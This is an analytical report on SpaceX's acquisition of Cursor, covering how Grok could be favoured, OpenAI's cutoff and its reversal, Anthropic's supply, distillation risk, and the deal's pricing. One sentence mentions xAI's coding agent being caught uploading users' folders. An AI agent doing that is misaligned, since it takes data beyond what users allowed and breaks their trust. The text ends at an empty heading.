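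Ryan Cummings, an economist at Stanford, called the overall market estimate "farcical" in Axios' *SpaceX's galaxy math* (2026). Axios compared it with Uber's 2019 prospectus, which claimed a $5.7 trillion market covering essentially every journey in 175 countries, including public transport trips. Such estimates can also be far too low. In 1997 Amazon told investors about a $90 billion market for books, but it later expanded into almost every other kind of product.

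A May 2025 forecast cited by Contrary Research put the whole market for AI-assisted software development at $2.8 billion by 2030. A year later, Cursor's revenue alone was higher than that. This revenue is better evidence of demand than either that forecast or SpaceX's $22.7 trillion figure, because customers have paid it. At September's rate, it was about 0.02% of SpaceX's figure.

### Turning Cursor users into Grok users

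Cursor's customers add to demand for Grok only when Grok handles their requests. SpaceX can influence which model handles a request in several ways without removing the other models.

The simplest way for SpaceX to influence which model people use is to change the default that new users get. Contrary Research described a version of Cursor that started new users on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Anysphere picked that model, and SpaceX can now pick another. The default matters most for beginners and people who don't follow the competition between models. Someone who already prefers Claude can change the setting in a few seconds.

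Automatic routing is more powerful because it selects a model for each request. In 2025, Contrary Research wrote that Cursor's "Auto-select" option tended to send quick jobs, such as correcting a line of code, to a fast model and harder ones to a larger model, choosing from 33 models. If 40% of requests went through the router and SpaceX adjusted it to send half of those to Grok, Grok would handle an extra 20% of Cursor's traffic without any customer choosing it.

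How far SpaceX should go depends on what a failure costs. At list prices, the tax fix costs $1.06 with Grok 4.7 and $5.50 with Claude Fable 5.1. Suppose the router tries Grok first and uses Fable when Grok fails, and that Fable always succeeds. If Grok succeeds with probability p, the average cost is:

1.06 + (1 − p) × 5.50

This is less than $5.50 whenever p is above 19%, so it makes sense to try Grok first even on tasks where it usually fails. But a failed attempt also wastes the developer's time. If that costs $10, the average cost becomes:

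1.06 + (1 − p) × 15.50

Now Grok has to succeed about 71% of the time.

On a fixed-price plan, SpaceX pays for the tokens, but the lost time is the customer's. SpaceX therefore has an incentive to route more work to Grok than its customers would choose. It also saves more than this example suggests, because running Grok costs it less than the list price. Customers who notice the difference can turn the router off or leave Cursor, which limits how much work SpaceX can route to Grok.

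Lower prices encourage people to choose Grok for themselves. A plan that includes $20 of usage at list prices covers 18 of these tax fixes with Grok 4.7, nine with GPT-5.6 Sol or three with Fable 5.1. SpaceX can also give away more usage. When it released Grok 4.6 in August, it doubled the usage included in Cursor and xAI's Grok Build for the first week, tbreak reported. The extra usage gives developers a reason to try a new model on real work, though some will go back to the old one when the offer ends.

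None of this works where Grok is unavailable. When Grok 4.5 came out, Axios noted that SpaceX had not yet released it in the European Union, so developers there would have had to keep using other models.

Existing contracts may matter most for large companies. If a company has already approved Cursor and pays by usage, its programmers can try a new Grok model without going through the purchasing process again. SpaceX might also sell Cursor and its other AI products together at a single price. Microsoft bundles Copilot in a similar way, and Contrary Research observed that larger teams may already be committed to Copilot as a result. SpaceX is in a weaker position to bundle because most companies depend on Microsoft's software and few depend on Grok.

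SpaceX also expected AI coding to keep its data centres busy. Everest Group went further, calling Colossus "infrastructure without a business model" unless SpaceX had software to go with it. That was plausible in April, but a month later Anthropic agreed to rent part of Colossus for $15 billion a year. Reports of Cursor's margins in the spring suggest that it spends roughly as much on models and computing as it takes in, or about $4.6 billion a year. At that level, Cursor would bring SpaceX's data centres less than a third as much business as Anthropic does, even if every user switched to Grok.

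### Revenue after the purchase

On 20 October SpaceX reported third-quarter results, its first to include Cursor. Revenue in the AI segment, which SpaceX had renamed "Super Intelligence", was $7.56 billion, up from $2.56 billion in the second quarter (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). Analysts had expected $6.47 billion.

Cursor's $608 million was only 8% of the segment's revenue and about 12% of the increase. Most of the growth must have come from renting out computing power. Cloud contracts had already brought in $1.6 billion in the second quarter, SiliconANGLE reported, while Grok, advertising on X and everything else brought in less than $1 billion. Anthropic's rent alone then rose to $3.75 billion a quarter, and Google was also renting capacity.

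Including Cursor makes the segment's own growth look faster than it was, as Ehsan pointed out, but the effect is small. Without Cursor, revenue would still have risen to about $6.95 billion, or 2.7 times the previous quarter's. Cursor matters more within the part of the business that sells AI software. Over a full quarter at the same rate, Cursor would bring in nearly $1.2 billion, more than Grok and X together earned in the second quarter.

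The results suggest that Cursor's growth was slowing. It grew about 24% a month between the end of 2025 and June, from $1.2 billion to $4 billion, but only 5% or 6% a month from then until early September, when it reached $4.6 billion. Asplund's June figure is an estimate, but even if the true figure was $3.5 billion, the monthly growth rate had fallen by about half.

This could mean that customers were leaving, or fewer were joining, because of the purchase. OpenAI's August notice that it would stop supplying models may also have put buyers off. But there are less worrying explanations. Cursor was already large, and few businesses keep growing by a quarter every month. SpaceX's own strategy may also have reduced revenue. A company that pays by usage and moves its tax fixes from Fable to Grok pays about a fifth as much for the same work. Cursor then takes in less money from that company,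 even though the customer is happier and SpaceX may earn more profit.

The September figures are also too early to show how many companies will stay. A customer that signed a one-year contract in the spring of 2026 would keep paying its subscription until 2027, whatever it thought of the new owner. It could cut its extra usage immediately, but programmers rarely want to change tools mid-project. The third quarter ended before OpenAI's original cutoff date and before SpaceX dropped the Cursor name. Ehsan therefore treated the fourth-quarter results as the more important test.

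### Replacing the Cursor name

When SpaceX renamed Cursor to Grok Build on 30 November, it said on X that it had also rewritten the product from scratch and made it three to ten times faster. It told users that "the core app experience is unchanged". AlternativeTo described the window for managing agents as reportedly three times more responsive, which is at the low end of SpaceX's range. Ehsan wrote that SpaceX was still testing that window publicly before a wider release.

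Little changed in practice for most customers. SpaceX kept the code editor and the choice of models, and announced no new prices. Companies' existing scripts for running Cursor automatically still worked. From 7 December, teams that call the agent from Slack or project tools such as GitHub and Jira have to type "@Build" instead of "@Cursor".

There is a good case for a single brand. SpaceX had been selling two coding agents that did much the same job, and customers might reasonably have wondered which one it would keep improving. With one product, it can concentrate its engineers, documentation and sales staff. SpaceX kept the agent harness, which Bonifacic credited with making Cursor popular. The new name also puts Grok in front of every developer who opens the tool, including those who use it only with Claude.

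SpaceX could have had most of these benefits while keeping the Cursor name. It could have closed xAI's terminal tool or relaunched it as part of Cursor. Microsoft similarly kept GitHub's name after buying the company in 2018, and GitHub Copilot became one of the most widely used coding assistants. The Grok Build name itself gives SpaceX publicity for Grok, but it replaced a name that programmers already knew and liked.

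The new name may also put off customers who wanted a tool that was not tied to one model. Ehsan wrote that developers had chosen Cursor partly for this reason and could take the Grok name as a sign of lock-in, where leaving a supplier becomes too difficult or expensive. Everest Group had warned in April that companies choosing a coding tool were increasingly committing to one supplier's whole range of products. The best coding model changed several times in 2026, and a company with a neutral tool could switch models each time without retraining its staff.

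SpaceX has tried to reassure these buyers. Michael Truell, who became its senior vice president of AI software after the purchase, said the company was "continuing to double down" on model choice. So far, Cursor has not become less neutral in practice under the SpaceX name. But Truell's promise depends partly on SpaceX's competitors, and customers can't easily check whether the router treats those competitors' models fairly.

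xAI's own agent had the same name in July, when users caught it uploading their folders. Security managers who remember the incident may connect it with the wrong product. Some companies will want to review the tool again for that reason alone, which weakens one of the main advantages of acquiring a product that its customers had already approved.

Individual developers can leave Cursor more easily than companies can. Anysphere built Cursor on Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's free editor, and made it easy for new users to bring their settings across. The two programs are still similar enough that going back, with Copilot or Claude Code added, takes little effort. Large companies move more slowly, but they supply most of Cursor's revenue and can reconsider at each contract renewal. For now, the new name probably does more to raise doubts among these customers than to win new ones for Grok.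 If Grok became the best coding model, the name could become a reason to choose the tool.

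## Access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models after the purchase

Cursor appealed to developers partly because they could move to a better model without changing tools. The purchase put this at risk by giving Anthropic and OpenAI a reason to stop supplying a competitor's product, and SpaceX a reason to favour Grok. Two weeks after the purchase closed, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw its models, but it reversed that decision on 2 December. Anthropic supplied Claude throughout.

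### The value of a neutral tool

Granda's warning that users might leave if SpaceX ended the free choice of models dates from April, when SpaceX held only an option.

Programmers switch models quickly when switching is easy. Tunguz reported that on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to models from many companies, Grok models handled nearly 6 trillion tokens a week at their peak in autumn 2025, close to Anthropic's and OpenAI's volumes. By April 2026 they handled 0.6 trillion. That 90% drop in about five months gave customers who saw it good reason to want a tool that wasn't tied to one supplier, and gave SpaceX equally good reason to want control over which models Cursor offered.

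The suppliers' incentives are less obvious. In the invented example of a heavy user, the supplier made $66 a month on the tokens it sold to Anysphere. It would have made only $7 if the same person had bought the supplier's own $40 subscription, so on these figures it should be willing to sell through Cursor.

But a reseller keeps the relationship with the user and can send requests elsewhere as soon as a cheaper model appears. Ding argued that model makers therefore want people to come to them directly, and imagined managers at Anthropic using a dashboard to try to shift usage from other companies' tools to Claude Code. The dashboard is a guess, but Anthropic and OpenAI did have this incentive, since both had built coding agents that compete with Cursor.

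After the purchase, each Claude or GPT request in Cursor helped SpaceX keep a customer, and SpaceX saved money whenever that customer picked Grok instead. When Cursor announced on 14 August that the purchase had closed, it promoted Grok 4.6 and did not mention any other company's models.

### OpenAI's notice of 28 August

On Friday 28 August, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end its contract to supply Cursor with its models, and proposed 12 November as the last day. The contract had a change-of-control clause, which lets one party leave if the other gets a new owner. Companies ask for such clauses because they may trust the firm they sign with but not whoever buys it later. OpenAI said it had only a limited time to use the clause and was giving the longest notice the contract allowed.

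SpaceX completed the purchase exactly 90 days before 12 November, so the contract probably gave OpenAI 90 days from the change of ownership to end it. If so, waiting beyond that period to see how SpaceX behaved might have forced OpenAI to supply a competitor until the contract expired. Giving notice made sense even if OpenAI hoped to negotiate new terms.

OpenAI's stated reason was that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms of service, given its experience with Musk's companies. It said that Twitter broke a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the company, but did not explain how in its notice. It also said that Musk admitted under oath earlier in 2026 that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms by training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. OpenAI added that xAI's own terms were similar. Twitter (now X) and xAI both belong to SpaceX.

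Musk's testimony is the stronger reason because it concerns the kind of misuse OpenAI feared and the same family of models that SpaceX now develops with Cursor's engineers. The Twitter dispute is older and involves a different business. OpenAI did not complain about Cursor itself, which had been its customer for nearly four years.

OpenAI left its existing models in Cursor until November but immediately refused to supply new ones, including Astra, its next major model. According to State of AI's *OpenAI Cut Cursor Off Over Musk* (2026), OpenAI had said on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk in its safety framework. OpenAI argued that it was more accountable for how customers used its models when those models were more capable. SpaceX was already comparing Grok 4.7 with GPT-6 Astra on 21 September, so Cursor apparently went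 without OpenAI's best models for at least ten weeks.

OpenAI also had a commercial motive that it did not mention. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that the withdrawal would strengthen Codex by removing a leading alternative harness for OpenAI's models. Withholding Astra fits both motives, because it kept OpenAI's most valuable outputs away from SpaceX and gave developers who wanted Astra a reason to use Codex.

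### How SpaceX could copy a rival's model

Distillation is training one model to produce outputs similar to another's. A company can do this by collecting the other model's answers, without access to its parameters or training data.

A coding tool is an unusually good place to collect them because the harness handles the whole session, from the prompt to the developer's final decision. Suppose Grok can fix a certain bug once in 50 attempts. It would need about 50 attempts to produce a success it could learn from through reinforcement learning, which would cost $53 at the list price of the Norwegian tax fix. If GPT has already fixed the same bug for a customer, Cursor's servers may hold a complete worked solution, and SpaceX would pay only to train Grok on it.

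Even a small share of Cursor's traffic would contain many such solutions. Suppose developers who allow training generate three trillion tokens a year, and OpenAI's models handle 5% of them. At the proportions in the tax example, that would be about 300,000 sessions, in which GPT wrote three billion tokens. Post-training can work with far less data than that. For a supplier with 40% of the traffic, the total would be 2.4 million sessions.

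IDC noted that nobody had accused Cursor of misusing OpenAI's models. But SpaceX now owns both the tool that receives their outputs and a model that could be trained on them, and OpenAI cannot inspect what happens in SpaceX's data centres.

A company acting in good faith would also have trouble keeping GPT's output out of its training data. If a developer keeps a function that GPT wrote and later asks Grok to change it, the Grok session will contain GPT's code. SpaceX could exclude every session that used GPT and still train on code that GPT wrote.

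### The 5% of traffic

Musk responded on X the next day that he "couldn't care less" (Shah and Kalia, *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*). Michael Truell, Cursor's co-founder and by then a SpaceX executive, was more conciliatory and said that the company was talking to OpenAI. According to State of AI, Truell also put OpenAI's models at roughly 5% of Cursor's traffic and said that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be neutral infrastructure, although he had just sold Cursor to one of OpenAI's competitors.

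Truell's figure is probably about right. He had a reason to make the loss look small, but an executive of a listed company takes a risk by publishing a false figure. It doesn't measure how many developers a cutoff would have affected. If a third of them sent 15% of their work to GPT, OpenAI's share would be 5%, but a third of users would have lost a model they used. The figure also depends partly on Cursor's automatic router, which Anysphere controls.

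A year after Anysphere added GPT-5, possibly to rely less on Anthropic, OpenAI's models accounted for only 5% of Cursor's traffic, by which Truell could have meant requests or tokens. Anysphere had reduced its dependence on OpenAI, but it still relied on Claude.

### Anthropic's decision to stay

Shah and Kalia reported that, hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said the company planned to increase the computing power behind Claude in Cursor. tbreak listed Claude and Google's Gemini among the models that would remain available in Cursor.

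Anthropic does not seem to have held back new versions as OpenAI did. SpaceX's September results on CursorBench included Fable 5.1, then Anthropic's newest public model, but only the older GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI. This is consistent with Cursor still getting new Claude models but no longer getting new GPT ones, although a company can test a model it doesn't resell. The supply contract is private, so its price, length and exit clauses are unknown.

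State of AI called Claude the most heavily used family of models in Cursor but gave neither a percentage nor a source. OpenAI's 5% leaves 95% for other models. If Claude, Gemini, Grok, Composer and a group of open models share that 95%, and Claude has the largest share, it must have at least 19% and could have much more.

Claude's share of Cursor's bills is probably larger than its share of traffic. Suppose developers give 40 of every 100 tax fixes to Claude Fable 5.1, 55 to Grok 4.7 and five to GPT-5.6 Sol. At list prices, Claude would account for 76% of the cost. Many people use cheaper Claude models, which would lower that figure, but SpaceX still has more to save by replacing Claude than by replacing GPT.

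Brown gave no reason for the decision, and Anthropic had twice restricted access to Claude when a competitor was involved. In June 2025, it cut off most of the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude, with less than five days' notice, because OpenAI was trying to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, explained that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. In January 2026, Anthropic blocked xAI's developers from Claude, which they had been using through Cursor, as The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* recounted. Seven months later, when SpaceX owned both xAI and Cursor, Anthropic offered more capacity.

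State of AI also pointed out that Anthropic's terms forbid customers from building products that compete with its services, a wider ban than OpenAI's or Google's limits on training models. The ban probably matters less than it seems, because Cursor had competed with Claude Code for more than a year with Anthropic's knowledge. Their contract must either allow this or contain a ban that Anthropic chose not to enforce.

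IDC thought that Anthropic treated Cursor differently from Windsurf because Anthropic needed SpaceX's computing power. Anthropic was short of capacity in the spring. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 6 May that the company had planned for tenfold growth and got about eightyfold, according to The Pragmatic Engineer. SpaceX can end Anthropic's lease on part of Colossus with 90 days' notice.

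Anthropic might have kept selling to Cursor even without the lease, because Cursor was a far bigger customer than Windsurf and OpenAI was a more dangerous competitor than SpaceX. But when a company is short of computing power, giving more of it to a competitor's tool leaves less for its own. The lease makes Anthropic's decision to keep selling easier to understand, so it was probably at least part of the reason.

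SpaceX and Anthropic pay each other, but most of the money goes to SpaceX. Anthropic's rent is more than three times what Cursor appears to spend on all models and computing, and only part of Cursor's spending goes to Anthropic. If SpaceX provoked a break with Anthropic, it would lose a great deal of revenue, and Anthropic would lose hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

The lease protects Cursor only while Anthropic needs the GPUs. If Anthropic finds enough capacity elsewhere, it can end the lease, and a dispute would then hurt it less. SpaceX and Cursor are also training a large model on Colossus, which will compete directly with Claude if it succeeds.

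Anthropic could also make Claude less attractive in other companies' tools without withdrawing it. In May it brought back support for outside agent tools on its paid Claude plans but put that usage on a separate monthly credit, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). Cursor buys Claude under its own contract, so the change probably did not affect it. Raising the wholesale price Cursor pays would also make Claude less attractive there, and customers might never know the cause.

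### What a cutoff would do to Cursor

Developers who lost OpenAI's models in Cursor could have supplied their own API key, a code that lets a model's maker identify customers and bill them directly. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that they would have paid OpenAI's standard prices. At those prices, three tax fixes a month with GPT-5.6 Sol cost $6.60 and sixty cost $132, on top of the Cursor subscription. Someone making sixty fixes a month would have a strong reason to try Codex.

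A user's own API key also doesn't restore everything. *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) explained that several of Cursor's most convenient features work only with models supplied through Cursor. IDC expected users to lose automatic routing and a single bill, among other things. Privacy may be a greater problem for a large company. Without Cursor's zero-retention contracts, it would have to negotiate its own terms with OpenAI before its programmers could continue.

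IDC argued that separate keys would help OpenAI trace and stop misuse, because each developer would have a direct contract with the company. This is true legally, but the model's answers would still pass through Cursor's harness.

Developers could also use OpenAI's own extension, which State of AI said would keep working inside Cursor. Those developers would stay in SpaceX's editor, but OpenAI would supply the agent and collect the payment.

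The cost of a cutoff to Cursor depends on which supplier withdraws its models. The table compares losing OpenAI, which handles 5% of Cursor's traffic, with losing Anthropic, which is assumed to handle 40%. It assumes that 20% of the affected work leaves Cursor, 10% continues with developers' own API keys, 50% moves to Grok and the remaining 20% moves to other models. Grok starts with 20% of traffic, and Cursor earns $4.6 billion a year, spread evenly across all traffic.

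| | OpenAI leaves | Anthropic leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic affected | 5% | 40% |
| Work that leaves Cursor | 1% | 8% |
| Work that continues with own keys | 0.5% | 4% |
| Revenue lost with departing work | $46 million | $368 million |
| Grok's share of remaining traffic | 22.7% | 43.5% |

These inputs are guesses, except for OpenAI's share and Cursor's revenue. The loss would be larger if developers who left took all their work with them. Cursor would then lose $736 million a year if the departing Claude users did as much work with other models as with Claude. It would also earn less from developers who stayed, because they would pay OpenAI or Anthropic directly or move to a cheaper model.

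After a cutoff, Cursor's profit might hold up better than its revenue. Cursor has been reselling outside models for roughly what they cost, and it loses less money when a heavy user on a fixed plan chooses Grok over Claude. A cutoff would also move customers to Grok, as SpaceX wants, while a competitor took the blame. This helps explain why Musk could sound indifferent about OpenAI. Losing Claude would be far riskier, because Claude's users have an obvious alternative in Claude Code and because Fable 5.1 scored well above Grok 4.7 on CursorBench 4.0.

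European customers would have had little legal protection. Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that the EU's rules on switching cloud services protect customers who choose to leave a provider, but not when the provider withdraws. A German company that bought Cursor to use GPT could have moved to another tool, but it could not have relied on those rules to keep OpenAI's models in Cursor. If it had signed a one-year contract on the day the purchase closed, it would have lost those models after three months.

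### The agreement of 2 December

On 12 November, OpenAI extended Cursor's access instead of ending it. If the 90-day reading of the contract is right, OpenAI would have needed SpaceX's consent to postpone the date without losing its right to cancel, so the two sides were probably already close to a deal.

OpenAI and SpaceX announced an agreement on Wednesday 2 December, two days after SpaceX changed Cursor's name to Grok Build. The tool would keep OpenAI's models and offer the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra and Sol 6.2. Constantin reported that OpenAI credited technical progress by both teams and said the agreement placed stronger protections on the use of its models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed financial terms, according to Dunya News' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

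The reasons OpenAI gave in August still applied, but OpenAI may have become more able to check that SpaceX was keeping its word. For example, SpaceX could label every session that involves a GPT model, delete the outputs after a fixed time and let OpenAI inspect the records. OpenAI may also have become better at detecting distillation on its own. The announcement did not describe the protections, so outsiders cannot judge how well they work or whether they cover code that GPT wrote once it is part of a customer's project.

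Either company could have gone without a deal, so neither could force the other to sign. At 5% of traffic, OpenAI's models would account for about $230 million of Cursor's yearly revenue. That is less than 1% of what SpaceX's AI segment earns in a year at its third-quarter rate, and OpenAI's income from Cursor was presumably similar.

SpaceX negotiated anyway, which doesn't fit well with Musk's claim that he couldn't care less. OpenAI's models were worth more to SpaceX than their share of traffic suggests, because losing them would have worried customers who used other models. A company that relied on Claude in Cursor could reasonably have wondered whether it would lose Claude next. This concern was more pressing because SpaceX had just named a tool with a reputation for neutrality after its own model.

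OpenAI also made a concession by letting a competitor's coding agent offer Astra, which it had reserved for its own products and other partners. In exchange, it got the restrictions on outputs it had asked for and a place in a tool that many large companies use. Its threat had become weaker once it let its deadline pass. The published terms look fairly even, but an undisclosed discount or minimum payment could make the deal favor either side.

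OpenAI's new agreement is a poor guide to how a dispute with Anthropic would end. Anthropic's models handle much more of Cursor's traffic than OpenAI's do, so losing them would do more damage, but Anthropic also depends on SpaceX for computing power, which OpenAI did not. It is also unclear how long the agreement with OpenAI lasts, or whether it covers the models that follow GPT-6.

Customers have only a general assurance from Grok Build, quoted by Dunya News, that it is "committed to supporting a variety of third-party models". State of AI pointed out that vendors advertise a choice of models far more often than they guarantee one by contract. A company that needs Claude or GPT in Grok Build could ask SpaceX for a contractual guarantee, but SpaceX can safely promise those models only for as long as its suppliers have committed to provide them.

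## The price and the alternatives to buying

By June 2026, SpaceX could either buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares or leave it independent and owe it $10 billion in cash. It therefore had to decide whether owning Cursor was worth an extra $50 billion.

### The April option

An option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a set price. Under the terms in its prospectus, SpaceX would owe a $1.5 billion termination fee and an $8.5 billion "deferred services fee" if it gave up the option, or if Cursor ended the agreement because SpaceX had seriously broken it.

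The termination fee was 2.5% of the purchase price, which is ordinary for such a fee. The services fee brought the total to 17%. Cursor did provide services for the joint work, including staff, datasets, prompts and code, according to *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value* (Nordqvist, 2026). But SpaceX had to pay both fees if it walked away, so abandoning the deal would have cost it the full 17%.

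Ashley wrote that the SpaceX deal replaced a funding round in which a group led by Andreessen Horowitz, Thrive Capital and Nvidia was reportedly about to invest $2 billion in Cursor. SpaceX's option to buy the company was exclusive, so Cursor couldn't look for another buyer either.

Buying Cursor would cost SpaceX $60 billion and walking away would cost $10 billion, so buying was the better choice if Cursor was worth more than $50 billion to SpaceX. If SpaceX had decided in June that Cursor was worth only $52 billion, it should still have bought it, because it would have lost $8 billion by buying and $10 billion by walking away.

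Ashley argued that the April deal, though it may look like a trap, was more rational than an immediate purchase. Suppose SpaceX thought Cursor had an equal chance of being worth $80 billion or $30 billion. Buying it at once for $60 billion would lose $5 billion on average. With the option, SpaceX would gain $20 billion in the good case and lose $10 billion in the bad one, for an average gain of $5 billion.

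The option was valuable only if SpaceX learned something before deciding. SpaceX had exercised it by 16 June, eight weeks after signing it and three weeks before the release of Grok 4.5, the first joint model. Granda had expected the decision to depend on whether the joint training succeeded. SpaceX may have relied on early internal results, or it may have already decided to buy Cursor.

Accounts differ on SpaceX's deadline for using the option. In April, The Next Web's *SpaceX secures option to buy AI coding startup Cursor for $60B* reported that it had until the end of the year. ABI Research's *SpaceX Signs US$60 Billion Merger Agreement with Cursor* put the deadline at 30 days after the stock market offering, or about 12 July. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Is Planning to Buy Startup Cursor 30 Days After IPO* (2026) had reported in May that SpaceX planned to buy Cursor then. SpaceX's summary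 of the option in the prospectus gives no deadline. By either reported deadline, SpaceX acted at least several weeks early.

### How many shares SpaceX issued

The merger agreement, which SpaceX published with its *Form 8-K* (2026), fixed Cursor's value at $60 billion. The number of shares depended on SpaceX's average share price, weighted by trading volume, over the seven trading days before closing. The $60 billion came to about 444 million shares at the offering price of $135, and would have come to 300 million at $200.

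This arrangement protected Cursor's owners until the deal closed. If SpaceX's share price fell, they would receive more shares, and SpaceX's existing shareholders would own less of the company. The companies also structured the merger as a tax-free reorganisation, which generally lets sellers put off paying tax until they sell their new shares. For many of Cursor's owners, $60 billion in shares was therefore worth more than the same amount in cash, as long as the share price held up.

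Nordqvist reported that, at closing, SpaceX allocated 389.3 million shares to Cursor's shareholders and 1.75 million to holders of vested stock units. Together, these were about 3% of SpaceX's 13.18 billion existing shares. SpaceX also took over 29.1 million unvested units and 44.4 million options held by Cursor's staff, which may become shares later. If the units and options are counted in SpaceX shares, the total is about 465 million, or 3.5% of the existing shares. This matches the pre-deal estimate in *A single new sentence in SpaceX’s amended IPO filing* (Tully, 2026).

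These figures also give a rough idea of SpaceX's share price in August. The $60 billion covered units and options as well as ordinary shares, so dividing it by 465 million gives an average price of about $129, slightly below the offering price. Leaving out the units and options entirely gives $153, so the average price can't have been higher than that.

The shares had been worth much more in mid-June. Tech Jacks Solutions' *SpaceX's Cursor Merger Filing* cited reports that SpaceX's market value had passed $2.85 trillion by the third day of trading, which works out to about $216 a share. At that price, SpaceX could have bought Cursor with 278 million shares. If the average price in August was $129, SpaceX had to issue about 187 million more shares than that, further diluting its existing shareholders.

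### Comparisons with revenue and other deals

Investors often compare a fast-growing company's price with its run-rate revenue. For Cursor, that ratio depends heavily on which revenue figure they use.

| Cursor's run-rate revenue | Date | $60 billion as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion, used by Granda | April 2026 | 30 |
| $3 billion, from Bloomberg | late April 2026 | 20 |
| $2.6 billion, businesses only | June 2026 | 23 |
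| about $4 billion, Asplund's estimate | June 2026 | 15 |
| $4.6 billion, from SpaceX's results | August and September 2026 | 13 |

Granda's revenue multiple of 30 was probably too high even in April. Capital Brief cited a Bloomberg report that put Cursor's revenue at $3 billion late that month, which fits the company's growth between December and June. The widely reported multiple of 23 leaves out revenue from individual subscribers. On the day SpaceX signed the merger agreement, the multiple was probably between 15 and 20.

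SpaceX paid 20% more than the $50 billion valuation in Cursor's planned funding round. Buyers of listed companies often pay a larger premium for control. But investors in a funding round usually buy a small number of preferred shares, which give them priority if the company does badly. This protection can make them willing to pay a higher price, so all of Cursor's shares together may have been worth less than $50 billion.

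Other deals for programming tools were priced at similar or higher multiples of revenue. Microsoft paid $7.5 billion in shares for GitHub in 2018, or 25 to 38 times GitHub's reported annual revenue of $200 million to $300 million. OpenAI's abandoned purchase of Windsurf in 2025 would have cost about $3 billion, or around 37 times Windsurf's run-rate revenue that July. SpaceX itself was worth about 95 times its 2025 revenue at its offering price.

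However, these comparisons favour Cursor, because it made much less profit per dollar of revenue than most software companies. If Cursor keeps 5% of its revenue after direct costs, its gross profit at September's rate is $230 million a year, and SpaceX paid about 260 times that. The price makes much more sense if Cursor can raise that share to 50% by moving customers from outside models to Grok and Composer, which would lower the multiple to 26.

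An investor who wants a 10% annual return on the extra $50 billion needs $5 billion a year in profit. If Cursor's operating margin eventually reaches 25%, it would need $20 billion in annual revenue to earn that, more than four times September's rate. At its recent growth of 5% or 6% a month, Cursor would get there in a little over two years. That is possible, but few companies of its size grow that fast for so long. Any improvement to Grok would lower the profit Cursor itself has to make.

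### PitchBook's case against the purchase

Granda called the price of Cursor "rich but not irrational". The main objection in PitchBook's note was that xAI was absorbing so much money without a clear route to catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI. xAI spent $13 billion on chips and data centres in 2025, and SpaceX took it over in February at a valuation of $250 billion. By April, about $17.5 billion had gone toward paying down xAI's debts, and SpaceX had committed at least another $10 billion to Cursor.

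Granda valued SpaceX's rocket and satellite business at about $1.5 trillion, compared with a rumoured $2 trillion for the whole company. Granda called the difference a "narrative premium" that depended mostly on xAI. On this view, SpaceX would have done better to spend the money on Starlink and Starship, the large reusable rocket it is developing.

SpaceX bought Cursor with shares, so the purchase took no cash away from Starship. It brought in cash, because Cursor had $2.7 billion at the end of January. But SpaceX could have sold a similar number of shares to investors and spent the proceeds on rockets. Walking away would have cost SpaceX $10 billion in fees, when it had only $15.85 billion in cash at the end of March, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing*. This may be why the agreement let SpaceX pay the fees in shares if it had not yet gone public.

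Granda's own valuation supports a better reply. If SpaceX was worth $1.5 trillion when the market valued it at $2 trillion, $60 billion of its shares were worth only $45 billion. The fee for walking away was in cash, which can't be overvalued. Owning Cursor would then have cost $35 billion more than not owning it, instead of $50 billion. Tully saw a danger that SpaceX might use "vastly overvalued shares as currency". That danger is greatest for sellers who keep the shares, but having overvalued shares to spend can also tempt a company to overpay.

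Granda also wrote in April that xAI was not closing the gap with its rivals. That soon looked too pessimistic, because by August Grok 4.6 had come within two points of the leader on one general index. But SpaceX's AI unit still needed a lot of money. It spent $15.83 billion on equipment and construction in the second quarter, about twice as much as in the first and six times its revenue.

### Cursor and the stock market offering

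A more cynical explanation is that SpaceX wanted Cursor mainly to appeal to investors before the offering. Ashley noted that the stock market values AI revenue more highly than aerospace revenue, and argued that the deal gave a rocket company with a struggling AI division a credible way to sell AI to large companies. Fortune (2026) wrote that Cursor "clearly plays a key role in the story" SpaceX was telling investors.

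SpaceX signed the option less than three weeks after confidentially filing paperwork for its public offering. Ashley pointed out that SpaceX avoided updating that paperwork by waiting until after the offering to buy. Waiting also let it pay in publicly traded shares. The merger agreement included a separate pricing rule, based on SpaceX's latest internal valuation, in case the company was still private.

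Granda expected that SpaceX would be able to leave Cursor's details out of the prospectus, which turned out to be half right. Investors learned that Cursor had $3.1 billion in assets and $550 million in liabilities, but Tully noted in June that its profits were still not public, so investors could not tell whether the company SpaceX might buy made money.

But the offering alone would have been a weak reason to sign the option, given the $10 billion fee. SpaceX raised $85.7 billion, so the Cursor deal would have had to raise the share price by about 13% for the extra proceeds to cover the fee. That was possible for a company whose valuation depended so much on its AI plans, but it was a lot to expect from one partnership.

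The strongest evidence against this explanation is that SpaceX went ahead after the offering. By 16 June it had investors' money and could have paid the fee. Dropping Cursor so soon after promoting it would have been embarrassing and might have hurt the share price, but SpaceX would have avoided issuing $60 billion in shares. By then SpaceX also had less need of Cursor to show that it could earn money from AI, because the prospectus included the lease to Anthropic, which promised several times as much revenue as Cursor. The offering explains why SpaceX used an option and paid in shares, and perhaps why it acted in April, but it doesn't explain very well why SpaceX completed the purchase.

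### Building alone, partnering or buying another company

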